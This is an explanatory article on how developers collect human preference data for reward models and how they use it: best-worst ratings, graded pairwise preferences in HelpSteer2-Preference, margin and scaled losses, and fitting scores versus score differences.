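A developer who wants a shorter task can ask raters to pick only the best and worst of four responses. As *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) explains, this gives the order of five of the six pairs. If raters follow Plackett–Luce and the responses are nearly equal, fitting Bradley–Terry to those five pairs stretches the reward gaps by about 10 per cent, compared with 83 per cent when fitting it only to the pair of best against worst.

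### What developers collect now

Many recent datasets contain pairs, but their raters do more than pick a winner. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which Nvidia released in 2024, an annotator scores each of two responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then says whether one is slightly better, better or much better, and writes a reason. Annotators can't choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences, but they can choose "neither response is valid".

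Three to five annotators judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts and dropped the 10 per cent of tasks where even those were too far apart. They also dropped a further 22 per cent where the average was roughly zero, so the data still contained ties even though annotators weren't allowed to choose them. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.49 to 0.88, but discarding disagreements would raise it whatever the quality of the judgements.

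Later collections still often use pairs, including the training data for the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models (2025) and the LFQA-HP-1M dataset (2026). *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* also has annotators mark the passages they like and dislike in each pair. The marking made the task only 9 per cent longer (455 seconds instead of 419), probably because annotators had already read the outputs and formed reasons for their preferences. Each task produced 10.4 training pairs on average, including 9.4 synthetic pairs based on the disliked passages. These pairs overlap, as pairs taken from a ranking do, so their number overstates the amount of evidence.

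Spoken reasons cost far more. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, explaining a judgement aloud took about five minutes, roughly five times as long as making it.

The usual argument for pairs is that people find them easier. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* suggests that raters struggle to produce a full ranking when the differences are subtle. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly argues that scores express more than comparisons but take more effort and vary more between annotators. Whether comparing is also faster depends on the material. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds to compare paintings and 27.3 seconds to score one. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) tested eight people on image captions and found no significant difference in speed, partly because a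 comparison requires about twice as much reading.

### Using the strength of a preference

If a rater calls one response "much better", a developer can put that strength into the loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares two ways of doing so, where m is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better:

margin loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

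The margin loss pushes the reward model to score the preferred response more than a margin m above the rejected one. The scaled loss gives a strong preference the weight of two or three ordinary ones.

The scaled loss and the margin loss both change what the reward means. Suppose a rater calls A much better a third of the time, A slightly better a third of the time, and B slightly better a third of the time. A wins two comparisons in three, so the ordinary loss gives it twice B's worth. With unlimited data, the scaled loss gives it four times B's worth and the margin loss about eight times. These last two figures combine how often A wins with how strongly people prefer it, so they no longer predict how often raters choose A. The scale is also arbitrary, since nothing guarantees that "much better" is three times as strong as "slightly better".

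The scaled loss nevertheless improved accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 91.5 to 92.7 per cent. The margin loss made no difference. A model trained only on the helpfulness scores reached 93.0 per cent, so pairs had no clear advantage over scores. Training that model further on the pairs with the scaled loss raised its accuracy to 93.7 per cent. The annotators saw both responses together when scoring them, which may have made the scores more consistent than separate ratings would be.

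### Fitting scores or differences between scores

A developer who has numerical scores can fit them directly or fit the differences between responses to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies when each works better. Suppose three responses score 5, 4 and 3 on an easy prompt, and three comparable responses score 3, 2 and 1 on a hard one. A reward model fitted to the scores must also predict the two-point drop between prompts. If it can't, fitting the scores may distort its rewards. A model fitted to the differences avoids this problem because the gaps between responses are the same for both prompts.

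If the responses to each prompt rarely differ in the quality that matters, comparing them provides little information, while scores from different prompts may still be informative. The researchers prove that, for linear rewards, neither fitting scores nor fitting differences is better in every case. In their simulations, fitting scores worked better when prompts didn't shift the scores and useful contrasts within prompts were rare. Fitting differences became better as the shifts grew.

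They also tested both methods on 1,000 prompts with scores from three existing reward models. They fitted a linear reward on 800 prompts and, on the other 200, measured how much reward they lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted score. Fitting differences clearly reduced this loss for all three reward models once each training prompt had at least 64 scored responses. With 512 responses per prompt, the reduction was 10 to 24 per cent. Human raters score far fewer responses per prompt, so these gains may not carry over to human ratings.

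Raising or lowering every score for a prompt by the same amount changes neither the differences between scores nor their ranking, so rankings may offer the same protection as differences. But Lee and colleagues prove their results for squared errors on numerical scores and leave the Bradley–Terry loss and rankings to future work. For one class of reward functions, their error bounds for both methods contain a term that shrinks only with more prompts, not with more responses per prompt. This is another reason to spend a fixed budget on more prompts once the lists reach four or five responses.
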